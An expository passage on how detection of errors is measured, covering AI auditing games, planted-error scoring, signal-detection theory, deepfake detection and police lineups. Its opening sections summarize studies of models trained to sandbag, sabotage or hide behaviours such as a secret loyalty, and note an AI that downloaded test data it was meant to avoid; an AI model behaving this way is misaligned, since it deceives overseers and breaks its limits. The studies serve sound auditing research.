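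*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger set of tests with a more generous scoring rule. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator questions a model, makes ten guesses about its hidden behavior, and succeeds if any guess is right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58% with its best additional tool. The rule is adequate for comparing tools, but a developer who received one correct warning and nine wrong ones would have to find out which one was correct. Every model in the set has a hidden behavior, so the tests can't measure how often an investigator would raise a false alarm about a model without one.

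In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team had to find which of five models were sandbagging, meaning that they performed below their real ability on certain tests. Three were benign but had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours and could not retrain the models. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and flagged all three benign ones. Without the benign models, the team would have appeared to catch half the sandbagging models with no false positives.

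Auditing worked better in an easier game. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two benign ones. One auditor had two hours to study transcripts and reports from an AI testing agent. He classified all five models correctly, assigning each saboteur more than a 97% chance of being one and each benign model less than 50%. Only one saboteur was identifiable from the agent's summaries and average scores. Evidence against the other two was hard to find among thousands of transcripts, and the auditor found it by reading those with the highest scores for concerning behavior.

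Five models and a single team or auditor are too few to estimate a detection rate in either game, and Taylor and colleagues acknowledge this about their own game.

### Deciding what counts as a finding

In the DiscoveryAgent experiment, Queen and colleagues used a language model to decide whether each of the reviewers' 54 findings matched one of the 36 planted errors. They did not tell the model who had written a finding or which group the reviewer was in. It accepted a match only if the reviewer had identified the specific claim that had been altered. The model judged every finding five times and gave the same matches each time for 53 of them. The researchers settled two doubtful cases themselves.

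This consistency shows that the rule gives repeatable results, but not that it is the best rule. A reviewer who writes "the accuracy in this table looks too high" may lead a colleague straight to a planted error, yet a strict rule gives no credit unless the reviewer identifies the altered claim. A lenient rule rewards vague complaints that could fit several errors. Testers can award partial credit, such as half a point for the right place and half for the right explanation, but the weights are arbitrary. It may be more informative to report separately how many errors people located and how many they explained correctly.

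Taylor and colleagues included explanation in their definition of success. To win outright, the auditing team had to assign every sandbagging model at least a 90% chance of sandbagging and every benign one no more than 50%. A referee also had to rate the evidence for every accusation at least 4 out of 7 for clarity, so a lucky guess would not have been enough.

Matching findings against a list of planted errors creates another problem because reviewers may find real errors that nobody planted. In the DiscoveryAgent experiment, 39 of the 54 findings matched nothing on the list. Some may have been mistaken, but an AI-written paper may well contain genuine faults of its own. Queen and colleagues used an audit agent on the same protein project and discovered that the AI had downloaded test data it was supposed to avoid. Under their matching rule, a reviewer who reported such a fault would score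 the same as one who invented a problem. The figures of 4.8% and 42.4% are therefore the lowest possible shares of valid findings. To get the true shares, experts would have to check every unmatched finding without knowing who reported it.

Even after such a check, the tester has a count of false alarms but not a rate. Twenty false findings may be tolerable in a 200-page report but would make a review of a two-page leaflet useless.

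### How radiologists score marks on a scan

Radiologists need a matching rule too, since a reader rarely marks the exact center of a lesion. *Investigation of viewing procedures for interpretation of breast tomosynthesis image volumes*, a study of three-dimensional breast scans, used a cylinder around each lesion. The cylinder extended a set distance beyond the lesion's edge and included three image slices above and below it. Marks inside the cylinder counted as finding the lesion, and all others as false marks. In a test of code review, the corresponding region might be the function that contains a planted bug, though the reviewer should also have to describe the bug correctly.

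If each document contains at most one planted error, a tester can use a method called localization ROC. The tester asks for one location and one confidence rating per document and counts a hit only if the location is right, as in *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task*. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean documents flagged. This method does not suit a paper with 36 errors because it records only one location per document.

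Free-response methods are better suited to documents that can contain several errors. For example, a nurse might review four patient leaflets and rate each suspected error from 1 (doubtful) to 3 (certain).

| Leaflet | Planted errors | Errors found | False marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | One, rated 3 | None |
| B | 3 | One, rated 2 | One, rated 1 |
| C | 0 | – | Two, rated 2 and 1 |
| D | 0 | – | None |

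The nurse found two of the four errors, or 50%, and made three false marks, or 0.75 per leaflet. These figures give one point on the free-response curve, and counting only marks rated 2 or higher gives another. Leaflet B heavily influences the result because it contains three of the four errors. *Lung nodule detection in chest X-rays using synthetic ground-truth data* corrects for this by giving the lesions in each patient weights that add up to 1. The nurse found A's one error and one of B's three, so the weighted share is (1 + ⅓)/2 = 67%.

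To get an area under the curve, radiologists compare each lesion's rating with that of the highest-rated false mark on each clean scan. A tie counts as ½, as in the programmer's example. *A Unified Inference Method for FROC-type Curves and Related Summary Indices* (2025) notes that a lesion the reader didn't mark has no rating, so it ranks below any mark and ties with a scan that has no marks.

Against leaflet C, whose highest false mark is a 2, the nurse's four errors score 1, ½, 0 and 0. Against leaflet D, which has no marks, they score 1, 1, ½ and ½. The total is 4.5 out of 8, which gives an area of 0.56. A nurse who marked nothing would get 0.5 because every comparison would be a tie. The weights raise the area to 0.71 because the nurse did well on the leaflet with one error and poorly on the leaflet with three. Since the weights can change the result this much, testers should choose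 them before they see the results.

The method works best with plenty of clean documents. *EXTRACOLONIC FINDINGS* used false marks from clean scans alone for one analysis, but had to include false marks from abnormal scans in the other because it had too few clean scans. The DiscoveryAgent experiment had no clean paper and did not collect confidence ratings, so nobody can compute an area from its results.

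### Clean copies of real papers

Clean documents are hard to obtain because real papers already contain mistakes. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, a test of 12 AI reviewers. They made four versions of each of 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. One version was an unaltered copy, and the other three normally had four planted errors each, one each in the citations, numbers, mathematics and general content. The 357 planted errors ranged from subtle, such as a wrong sign on a minor term, to blatant, such as percentages that add up to more than 100.

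The unaltered copies had no planted errors but did contain other errors, so the researchers checked what the AI reviewers flagged in them instead of counting every flag as a false alarm. Computer programs recalculated disputed numbers and mathematics, and panels of language models judged the other flags. These checks sorted the flags into confirmed problems, false positives and ambiguous cases. For most of the AI reviewers, less than 10% of the flags were clearly false.

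This percentage is the share of flags that were false, not a false-alarm rate, and the difference matters when a reviewer becomes more selective. Zubeldia and colleagues ran the language model GPT-5.5 on the machine-learning papers with either a one-sentence prompt or long instructions.

| GPT-5.5 on machine-learning papers | One-sentence prompt | Long instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 63.9% | 81.1% |
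| Flags on the 15 unaltered copies | 131 | 69 |
| Flags judged false | 12 | 9 |
| Share of flags judged false | 9.2% | 13.0% |
| False flags per unaltered copy | 0.8 | 0.6 |

With the long instructions, GPT-5.5 found more errors and raised fewer false flags per paper, so it did better on both axes of a free-response plot. The share of its flags that were false still rose, because it made far fewer of the general criticisms that were rarely wrong. An editor who has to check every flag needs to know both the number of false flags per paper and their share of all flags.

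These results are for AI reviewers, but the same design would work with people. It would be expensive, since experts would have to judge every finding that matched no planted error. Zubeldia and colleagues relied mainly on language models to judge these findings. Their human check covered only whether reviewers had found the planted errors in one paper, not the judgments about false positives.

### Marking errors in translations

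Machine translation researchers have faced a related choice between asking people for an overall score and asking them to mark errors. For years, the annual evaluation campaigns of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) relied on crowd workers and others who scored each translation from 0 to 100. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag and colleagues had professional translators reexamine English-to-German and Chinese-to-English outputs from the 2020 campaign. The translators read each sentence in the context of its document, marked the errors and classified them by type and severity. The scoring usually deducted five points for a major error and one for a minor error.

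The resulting ranking differed substantially from the one based on the crowd workers' scores. The professionals clearly preferred human translations to machine ones, while the crowd workers had rated some machine systems as highly as human translators or higher. When professional translators gave overall ratings instead of marking errors, their rankings were also much closer to the error-based ones than the crowd workers' were, so much of the change came from using experts rather than from the new format.

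WMT's contest for automatic quality measures began using expert error marking as its standard in 2021. The full method is slow and requires trained annotators, so Kocmi and colleagues proposed a simpler one in *Error Span Annotation* (2024). Annotators highlight each error, mark it as major or minor without classifying its type, and then score the whole passage from 0 to 100. WMT adopted this combination of free report and rating for its main campaign in 2024.

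In these campaigns, the marks measure translation quality, not annotator skill. Nobody plants the errors, so if an annotator marks two, there is no answer key to show whether the translation had two errors or ten.

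## Do different formats measure the same ability?

The arithmetic that links the formats gave the nurse a d′ of 1 in every test. Researchers disagree about whether a real person's d′ would also stay the same. Some hold that a person has one level of ability, which every format reveals once the tester corrects for the criterion and for the extra item in a forced choice. Others hold that a new format changes how people use the evidence, so a score from one format may not carry over to another. *Stimulus Effects and the Mediation of Recognition Memory*, for example, raises the possibility that people weigh memory evidence differently in yes/no and forced-choice tests.

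If both formats measure the same ability, a developer whose reviewers score 76% in 2AFC can calculate that those reviewers will judge about 69% of replies correctly when they see them one at a time. Otherwise, the developer has to test the reviewers on single replies as well.

### Testing the √2 prediction

The √2 rule predicts that sensitivity is about 41% higher in 2AFC than in yes/no. Vision researchers often test this prediction with two-interval forced choice, in which two stimuli appear one after the other and the observer says which contained the signal.

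In *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures*, Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney (2008) re-analyzed seventeen experiments from three laboratories. They found little support for the common beliefs that the task is free of bias and that its structure leaves sensitivity unchanged. They then ran an experiment comparing forced choice with two yes/no judgments in a row, one for each interval, with the same timing. The results contradicted both the √2 prediction and the difference model behind it, in which people compare the evidence from the two intervals and choose the interval with more.

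*Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* (2011) reanalyzes published data and also rejects the standard difference model. Accuracy often depended strongly on whether the signal came first or second. The paper considers a different model, in which observers are sometimes undecided.

According to Langley (2006), in *d' is not appropriate for contrasting yes-no and forced-choice recognition*, the prediction holds when people detect a signal but sometimes fails when they discriminate between two kinds of item. Langley tested it in three experiments under conditions that earlier research suggested were ideal, and it failed in all three. Checking AI outputs is closer to discrimination, since a nurse has to tell a false reply from a true one, and both contain substantial text.

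These failures are evidence against a particular formula, which assumes two bell curves of equal width. The formula's conversion between formats could be wrong even if a person's ability stays the same.

### Predicting one memory test from another

Jang, Wixted and Huber (2009), in *Testing Signal-Detection Models of Yes/No and Two-Alternative Forced-Choice Recognition Memory*, tested the same people in both formats. Thirty-four students studied 280 words for five seconds each. The test then mixed single words, which the students rated from "certain no" to "certain yes", with pairs containing one studied word and one new word. Each student therefore drew on the same memories in both formats and could not prepare for one in particular.

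The researchers compared several models of how people produce the ratings. Three of them can produce the lopsided ROC curves typical of memory. In the unequal-variance model, memory strength varies more for studied words than for new ones. In the dual-process model, people either recollect a studied word outright or rely on a vaguer sense of familiarity. In the mixture model, people attended to some of the words on the list and gave little or no attention to the rest.

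Each model's fit to the pooled yes/no ratings yields a prediction for 2AFC.

| Model | Fit to the yes/no ratings | Predicted 2AFC accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal variance | Target curve centered on 1.08 and 1.39 times as wide | Φ(1.08/√(1 + 1.39²)) = 74% |
| Dual process | 27% of studied words recollected, familiarity d′ of 0.50 for the rest | 0.27 + 0.73 × Φ(0.50/√2) = 74% |
| Mixture | d′ of 1.77 for 58% of studied words, 0.05 for the rest | 0.58 × Φ(1.77/√2) + 0.42 × Φ(0.05/√2) = 73% |

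The students averaged 73%. The three models' predictions agree because 2AFC accuracy equals the area under the yes/no ROC curve, whatever its shape, and all three models fitted nearly the same curve. Predictions for individual students were also fairly good, accounting for 69% of the variation in forced-choice accuracy whichever model Jang and colleagues used. Sampling error explains part of the rest, since each student made only 140 forced choices.

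A tester who had only one hit rate and one false-alarm rate would have predicted 2AFC accuracy less well. If a person whose memory fits the first row of the table uses a strict criterion and calls 5% of new words old, their hit rate is 34% and d′ is 1.24, so the √2 rule predicts 81% correct in 2AFC. If the same person uses a lenient criterion and calls 50% of new words old, their hit rate is 78% and d′ is 0.78, so the rule predicts 71%. The √2 rule's prediction can therefore be too high or too low even if the person's memory is identical in both tests.

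Kroll, Yonelinas and colleagues (2002), in *Separating sensitivity from response bias*, had already argued that the traditional model distorted comparisons between the formats. When they used two-factor models instead of one-factor models, memory accuracy did not differ between yes/no and forced choice, and both tests appeared to rely on the same memory processes.

Jang and colleagues preferred the unequal-variance model to the dual-process model that Kroll and colleagues had supported. They fitted each model to both formats at once, with a penalty for extra parameters. The unequal-variance model fit best for 40% of their own students and 65% of the participants in an earlier experiment by Smith and Duncan, compared with 24% and 21% for the dual-process model. That lead is modest, and Jang and colleagues also showed that such comparisons can easily mislead. Smith and Duncan had favored the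 unequal-variance model because its estimates from the two formats matched more closely. But when Jang and colleagues simulated people whose memories worked exactly as the dual-process model describes, the unequal-variance model's estimates still matched more closely.

The dispute over memory processes matters little to someone who only wants to convert a score from one format to another. The memory results support the view that different formats measure a single ability, if the tester collects ratings and uses the whole ROC curve.

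### What people do with two items

Even a correct conversion assumes that people compare the items. Pritchett and Murray (2015), in *Classification images reveal decision variables and strategies in forced choice tasks*, tested that assumption more directly than a comparison of scores can. They showed observers simple shapes covered in random visual noise. They used thousands of answers to work out which parts of the image influenced each observer, and from that estimated how much evidence each stimulus had provided on each trial. They could then see how the observer's choice depended on the evidence from the two stimuli.

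In one experiment, a black disk and a white disk appeared one after the other, and three observers reported the order in about 9,900 trials each. All three behaved as the difference model predicts. In another, nine observers judged which of two side-by-side disks was brighter. They still seemed to compare the disks, but they chose less reliably when the evidence from both was weak, which none of the standard models predicts. They may have been unsure exactly where to look. Pritchett and Murray conclude that strategies have to be studied task by task, because even small changes in a task can alter them.

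They also describe two strategies that involve no comparison. In one, the observer ignores one of the items. In the other, the observer judges each item separately and guesses when the two verdicts conflict with the rule that exactly one item is a target. With either strategy, the nurse would lose the whole advantage of forced choice.

Suppose the nurse reads only the reply on the left, picks it if it seems bad and otherwise picks the one on the right. Let *H* be the nurse's hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate. When the bad reply is on the left, the nurse is right with probability *H*. When it is on the right, the nurse is right with probability 1 − *F*. The average is

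½(1 + *H* − *F*),

which is also the percentage correct in a yes/no test with equal numbers of bad and clean replies. Two separate verdicts give the same result. The nurse is right if both verdicts are right, with probability *H*(1 − *F*), and half the time if both replies seem bad or both seem fine, which adds ½[*HF* + (1 − *H*)(1 − *F*)]. The sum simplifies to ½(1 + *H* − *F*).

With a d′ of 1 and a neutral criterion, the nurse would score 69% instead of 76%, and with the strict criterion that flags only 5% of clean replies, about 60%. Forced choice therefore serves its purpose of keeping caution out of the score only when people compare the two replies.

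### Why the gain varies

Other departures from the theory raise or lower forced-choice scores even though the nurse's knowledge of drugs stays the same. Two replies from the same chatbot may share a confident tone that makes both seem a little more or less suspicious. A nurse who compares them can discount the shared tone. If ρ is the correlation between the two levels of suspicion, the variance of their difference is 2(1 − ρ) instead of 2, and accuracy becomes Φ(d′/√(2(1 − ρ))). A correlation of 0.5 raises the score from 76% to 84%.

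Memory has the opposite effect. By the end of the second reply, the nurse may have forgotten details of the first, which adds noise to the comparison. *Contradictory Behavioral Biases Result from the Influence of Past Stimuli on Perception* describes another complication, in which stimuli from earlier trials affect how people perceive current ones.

A shifting criterion mainly lowers yes/no scores. If the nurse is stricter after a string of false alarms and laxer after lunch, these shifts act like extra noise in the evidence. When the nurse compares two replies, an overall change in strictness affects both equally and cancels out.

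A preference for one side or interval can also shift from trial to trial. *The Role of Response Bias in Perceptual Learning* reports forced-choice data with almost no bias overall (*c* = 0.03). But people had a bias of 0.25 toward the second interval after a correct "second" and 0.19 toward the first after a correct "first". After mistakes, they were biased against the answer they had just given. The usual check that about half of all answers went each way would not have revealed these biases.

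The table applies each departure to a nurse with a d′ of 1. The third column gives the 2AFC accuracy that the √2 rule predicts from the yes/no score.

| Departure | Yes/no accuracy | Predicted 2AFC accuracy | Actual 2AFC accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 76% | 76% |
| Suspicion correlated at 0.5 | 69% | 76% | 84% |
| First reply partly forgotten (noise variance of 1 added) | 69% | 76% | 72% |
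| Only one reply judged | 69% | 76% | 69% |
| Lean to one side by half a standard deviation of the difference | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Criterion wanders with a standard deviation of 1 | 64% | 69% | 76% |

Several of these can happen at once and offset one another, so a score can match the prediction even if people did not behave as the theory assumes.

### Deepfakes side by side and one at a time

*Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) used both formats with AI-made videos. In the first experiment, 5,524 visitors to a public website saw deepfake videos beside the genuine videos they came from and picked the fake. Their average score was about 80%, according to Groh in Vitak's podcast *Are You Better Than a Machine at Spotting a Deepfake?* In the second experiment, 9,188 visitors and 304 paid recruits watched one video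 at a time and rated it on a slider that ran from "100% confidence this is NOT a DeepFake" to 100% confidence that it was.

The forced-choice score of 80% can be used to predict accuracy on single videos. Since z(0.80) = 0.84, d′ is √2 × 0.84 = 1.19, and a judge with that d′ and no bias toward either answer should be right Φ(1.19/2) = 72% of the time.

Recruits correctly identified 66% of the single videos. Visitors identified 69%, and those who watched at least ten identified 72%. Groh and colleagues altered half of the presentations by turning the video upside down, covering the actor's eyes or misaligning the top and bottom halves of the face, so their counts for the unaltered videos make a fairer comparison.

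| Group | Fakes called fake | Real videos called fake | Correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted from side-by-side score | – | – | 72% | 1.19 |
| Website visitors | 68% | 22% | 73% | 1.22 |
| Paid recruits | 60% | 25% | 67% | 0.92 |

The visitors match the prediction almost exactly, and they are the better comparison because the side-by-side experiment also used visitors. The recruits score well below the prediction. Their d′ corresponds to 74% correct in forced choice, compared with 81% for the visitors. Changing the participants therefore affects the score here about as much as changing the format does for a nurse with a d′ of 1.

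The two experiments also used different videos. For the pairs, Groh and colleagues chose deepfakes that had fooled their own detection model, and left out obvious ones with rapidly flickering faces. For the single videos, they drew at random from a contest's test set, where a flickering face raised recruits' accuracy by 24 percentage points. The fakes in the pairs were therefore probably harder to spot. If so, the 80% result for the pairs is more impressive than it looks.

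On the other hand, every fake in a pair appeared beside its source, with the same actor, room and lighting, so viewers could look for differences. If this produced a correlation of 0.5 between how suspicious viewers found the two videos, 80% correct would imply a d′ of only 0.84 and a predicted score of 66% for single videos. Harder fakes and side-by-side sources bias the comparison in opposite directions, so the close match may be partly luck.

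The slider adds a smaller uncertainty. It started at the midpoint, "just as likely a DeepFake as not", and the table leaves out the answers that stayed there, about 7% of those on the unaltered videos. When *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) reused some of the data, it assigned midpoint answers to "fake" or "real" at random. If half of the visitors' midpoint answers were about fakes, random assignment would lower the visitors' d′ from 1.22 to about 1.13.

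Feedback is a less likely explanation. Viewers in the side-by-side experiment learned the right answer after every choice, but Groh and colleagues found no evidence that viewers improved over the first ten pairs.

The study's results fit the √2 rule, as did the rough comparison of two-party and three-party Turing tests of ELIZA, but they would also fit a gain from comparison quite different from √2.

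### Newer fakes

The videos in Groh and colleagues' study came from a contest that ended in 2020, so the percentages reflect how well people detected the fakes of that time. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) used more recent face swaps in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, and had 200 people rate single videos on a five-point scale. People were right 74% of the time on a standard set of YouTube-based videos and 78% of the time on home recordings made with phones. The AUCs were 0.82 and 0.85, which predict 82% and 85% correct if people had to pick the fake from a random pair of one real and one fake video, though the researchers did not run that test.

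Scores are much lower on other material. People were close to chance on Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' still images of faces and on the mixed media in *As Good as a Coin Toss*. *Warning* reports an AUC for fake speech of 0.74 among listeners who had not heard examples beforehand and 0.76 among those who had.

These differences are larger than the gain that theory predicts from a second item, so we can learn very little about the effect of format by comparing a forced-choice study of one set of fakes with a yes/no study of another.

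### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have given people the same AI outputs in three or four formats. Bansal and colleagues collected ratings and choices for the same chatbot responses, but the responses had no planted errors, so the results show whether people were consistent but not whether they were right.

A decisive experiment could have nurses check 100 statements from AI-written drug leaflets, each with a planted error, along with a corrected version of each. Every nurse would work in every format but would see both versions of a statement only when they were deliberately paired. The experimenters would vary the order of the formats, assign statements to formats at random, and describe the errors in the same words each time.

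The nurses would give yes/no verdicts on some statements and confidence ratings on others. One forced-choice condition would pair each false statement with an unrelated true one, and another would pair it with its corrected version. In the free-report condition, the nurses would search whole leaflets containing the same kinds of error.

The area under the ratings curve predicts the nurses' score on pairs of unrelated statements. If the nurses reach that score, they are probably using the same ability in both formats. If they only match their percentage correct in the yes/no format, they are probably judging each statement separately. If they score higher still when a statement is paired with its corrected version, the increase would measure how much the contrast helps. For free report, the experimenters could compare hit rates at the same number of false alarms per statement. A lower hit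 rate in free report would show how much people miss because they have to search or because they keep doubts to themselves.

If the yes/no score were already known exactly, about 340 independent forced choices by nurses with a d′ of 1 would give an 80% chance of distinguishing a true score of 76% from the 69% expected if they didn't compare the options. Measuring the yes/no score too, and checking whether the same nurses score highest in every format, would take several thousand judgments.

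## Does comparing outputs side by side improve detection? Evidence from police lineups

Research on police lineups comes closest to the missing experiment. Psychologists play people a film of a crime, then show them a suspect's face alone, beside other faces, or in a series of faces presented one at a time. The researchers know who committed the crime, so they can score every answer. The subject also matters outside the laboratory, as *Toward a more comprehensive modeling of sequential lineups* (Kellen and McAdoo, 2022) reports that 63% of the Innocence Project's 232 exonerations involved a mistaken identification from a lineup.

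### Showups and lineups

In a showup, the police show a witness one person, the suspect, and ask whether this is the culprit. In a simultaneous lineup, the witness sees the suspect together with several people whom the police know to be innocent, called fillers (usually five). In a sequential lineup, the witness sees the same people one at a time and says yes or no to each. The first "yes" usually ends the procedure.

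A showup is a yes/no test. A simultaneous lineup resembles a forced choice among six people, except that the culprit may be absent and the witness may reject everyone. Kaesler, Dunn and colleagues (2020), in *Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?*, treat a lineup as two decisions, whether the culprit is present and, if so, which person it is. A forced choice involves only the second decision. A sequential lineup is a series of yes/no tests in which an early false alarm can prevent the witness from seeing the culprit.

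Researchers give some witnesses a target-present lineup, which contains the culprit, and others a target-absent lineup, in which an innocent suspect replaces the culprit. The hit rate is the share of target-present lineups in which the witness picks the culprit. The false-alarm rate is the share of target-absent lineups in which the witness picks the innocent suspect. Picking a filler, one of the other people in the lineup, is also a mistake, but it puts nobody in danger of conviction, so it counts toward neither rate. In an example from *Theoretical vs. empirical discriminability* (Wixted and Mickes, 2018), witnesses pick the innocent suspect in 6% of target-absent lineups and a filler in 30%, so the false-alarm rate is 6%, not 36%. If the innocent suspect doesn't stand out from five fillers, this rate cannot exceed one in six, even when every witness picks somebody.

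### The case for sequential lineups

In 1985, the psychologists Lindsay and Wells proposed the sequential lineup to protect innocent suspects. They argued that witnesses who see all the faces together tend to pick whoever looks most like the culprit, even when the culprit isn't in the lineup. Witnesses who see one face at a time have to compare each face with their memory of the culprit instead.

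Their experiment supported the idea, and so did a 2011 meta-analysis by Steblay, Dysart and Wells.

| Study and procedure | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Diagnosticity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsay and Wells, simultaneous | 57% | 42% | 1.36 |
| Lindsay and Wells, sequential | 50% | 17% | 2.94 |
| Meta-analysis, simultaneous | 52% | 28% | 1.86 |
| Meta-analysis, sequential | 44% | 15% | 2.93 |

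Sequential lineups lowered both rates, so the researchers weighed the lost hits against the avoided false alarms using the diagnosticity ratio, which is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. If half of all suspects are guilty, a ratio of 2.94 means that a suspect identified by a witness has a 2.94/3.94, or 75%, chance of being guilty. For the simultaneous lineup in the first row, that chance is 58%.

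The research changed police practice. By 2013, about 30% of American law enforcement agencies had adopted sequential lineups, either as their standard procedure or as an option.

### How caution raises the ratio

The diagnosticity ratio also rises when witnesses become more cautious but no more accurate at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones. The nurse with a d′ of 1 had a ratio of 2.2 at the neutral criterion and 5.2 at the strict one. When the two bell curves have equal width, a stricter criterion always raises the ratio.

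Raising the criterion increases the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. This quotient equals the average of f₁/f₀ over the innocent suspects who exceed the criterion, where f₁/f₀ is the ratio of curve heights from the clinic's cost calculation, with f₁ now standing for guilty suspects and f₀ for innocent ones. Since f₁/f₀ grows with the strength of the match to memory, a higher criterion removes the innocent suspects with the lowest values, which raises the average.

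Real witnesses show the same pattern. Mickes, Flowe and Wixted (2012), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis of Eyewitness Memory*, recalculated results from an earlier study by Brewer and Wells, in which witnesses to a film saw simultaneous lineups containing a waiter. For the same witnesses and lineups, the ratio was 8.9 when they counted every identification and 46.1 when they counted only identifications made with at least 90% confidence.

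A procedure can therefore have a higher ratio and still be worse. Wixted and Mickes imagine a procedure A with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and a procedure B with rates of 60% and 2%. B has the higher ratio, 30 compared with 16. But if the police told witnesses under A to be more careful, its rates might fall to 65% and 2%. Witnesses would then identify more culprits under A than under B, without identifying more innocent suspects.

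### The first ROC experiments

Mickes and colleagues compared the two kinds of lineup over a range of criteria. Their participants watched a film of a man stealing a laptop from an empty office, solved anagrams, and then saw one lineup. Those who identified somebody rated their confidence, and the researchers used these ratings to plot an ROC curve.

The three experiments tested 598 students, 631 online participants and another 556 online participants, respectively. In the third, the innocent suspect was a digitally altered photograph of the thief, which made the task much harder. The table compares hit rates at points where the two procedures had nearly the same false-alarm rate.

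| Experiment | False-alarm rate | Simultaneous hit rate | Sequential hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 5% | 55% | 33% |
| Online participants | 6% | 43% | 36% |
| Online participants, look-alike suspect | 20–21% | 47% | 39% |

The simultaneous lineup did better at these points in all three experiments, but the difference in area under the curves was statistically significant only among the students. With the look-alike suspect, the two curves were close, and the sequential lineup did slightly better at the strictest cutoff. The experiments are good evidence that sequential lineups are not superior, but only modest evidence that simultaneous lineups are.

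The second experiment also shows how the old measure could have led to the conclusion that sequential lineups are better. If witnesses had picked anyone they were at least 10% sure of in simultaneous lineups, but only someone they were at least 60% sure of in sequential lineups, the ratios would have been 5.4 and 6.4, favoring the sequential lineup. But if the police had counted simultaneous identifications only when witnesses were at least 70% confident, the simultaneous ratio would have been 7.6, with more hits than the sequential lineup and practically the same false-alarm rate.

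### Discounting what all the faces share

*A Signal-Detection-Based Diagnostic-Feature Model of Eyewitness Identification* (Wixted and Mickes, 2014) proposes diagnostic feature detection as an explanation for why witnesses might do better with simultaneous lineups, where they see all the faces together. Police choose fillers who fit the witness's description of the culprit, so if the witness described a young man with dark hair and a beard, everyone in the lineup has those features. The shared features therefore can't distinguish a guilty suspect from an innocent one. A witness at a showup, who sees the suspect alone, may still treat the beard as evidence because it matches the one they remember. A witness who sees six bearded men can ignore the beards and concentrate on features that differ, such as the eyes or the shape of the nose.

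A nurse who compares replies from one chatbot can discount their shared tone in the same way.

A simple model shows how much this could help. Suppose a witness has to judge one marked suspect and uses five other faces only for comparison. Let ρ be the share of the variation in each face's match to memory that comes from features common to all six. The witness subtracts the average match of the other five faces from the suspect's match, and the common part cancels. The remaining variance is 1 − ρ from the suspect plus (1 − ρ)/5 from the average of the others, so sensitivity becomes

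d′ / √[1.2(1 − ρ)].

If a witness has a sensitivity (d′) of 1, comparing faces raises it to 1.29 when the faces share half of their variation (ρ = 0.5). When they share none (ρ = 0), comparison lowers it to 0.91 because the other faces contribute only noise. In this model, comparison helps only when ρ is greater than one sixth.

### Fillers that absorb mistakes

Wells and colleagues explain the advantage of simultaneous lineups over showups differently, through what researchers call filler siphoning. If a witness with a poor memory makes a mistaken identification at a showup, it can only fall on the innocent suspect. In a lineup, most such mistakes fall on fillers. Fillers also draw some choices away from guilty suspects, but fewer, because the culprit usually matches the witness's memory better than the fillers do. Filler siphoning can therefore protect innocent suspects even if the lineup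 doesn't help the witness see the differences between faces more clearly.

The table shows the expected results for a witness with a d′ of 1 in every procedure. Each lineup has six people, the innocent suspect resembles the culprit no more than the fillers do, and the matches are independent. In the simultaneous lineup, the witness picks the best match if it exceeds the criterion. In the sequential lineup, the witness picks the first face whose match exceeds it.

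| Procedure | Criterion | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showup | 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 2.2 |
| Showup | 1.04 | 48% | 15% | 3.3 |
| Simultaneous lineup | 0.5 | 43% | 15% | 2.9 |
| Sequential lineup | 0.5 | 33% | 15% | 2.2 |
| Sequential lineup | 1.0 | 34% | 11% | 3.2 |

At the same criterion, moving from a showup to a simultaneous lineup cuts false alarms by about half and hits by 37%, so the ratio of hits to false alarms rises. But a witness who uses a stricter criterion at the showup can match the lineup's 15% false-alarm rate and get a hit rate of 48%, compared with 43% for the lineup. In this model, siphoning, where fillers draw choices away from the suspect, has much the same effect as caution and doesn't raise the ROC curve.

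Wetmore, McAdoo and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of fillers on lineup performance*, found that lineups had a small advantage over showups under some conditions. They simulated 10,000 witnesses at a time with a computer model that represents each face as a list of 100 features. When fillers and innocent suspects shared 30% of their features with the culprit, lineups and showups had the same ROC curve. When they shared 75%, lineups had a somewhat higher curve, though lineups of six or twelve people did no better than lineups of three. This advantage was too small to explain the one that real witnesses get from lineups. Letting the criterion vary from witness to witness could produce an advantage of about the right size, but mainly by making showups worse.

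### Faces that witnesses cannot choose

Colloff and Wixted (2019), in *Why are lineups better than showups?*, separated the two explanations with a procedure called a simultaneous showup. The witness sees six faces, with a red border around the suspect, and is told that the other five (the fillers) are not suspects. The witness then decides only whether the person in the red border committed the crime. The witness can compare the faces but cannot pick a filler, so fillers cannot draw wrong choices away from the suspect.

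The participants, all students, watched films of a mugging and a graffiti attack. In the first experiment, with 1,041 people, the extra faces made no difference overall. They helped with the graffiti film, where d′ was 1.48 with them and 1.12 without. For the mugging film, d′ was lower with the extra faces (0.25) than without them (0.59).

Colloff and Wixted traced the problem to the innocent suspect in the mugging, who looked more like the mugger than the fillers did. When other participants saw the same faces in an ordinary target-absent lineup, 45% of those who picked someone picked him, compared with the 17% expected by chance. The researchers had checked the lineup beforehand in the usual way, by asking people who had not seen the film to pick the person who best fitted a written description of the mugger. Only 22.5% picked the innocent suspect, so the check did not reveal the problem.

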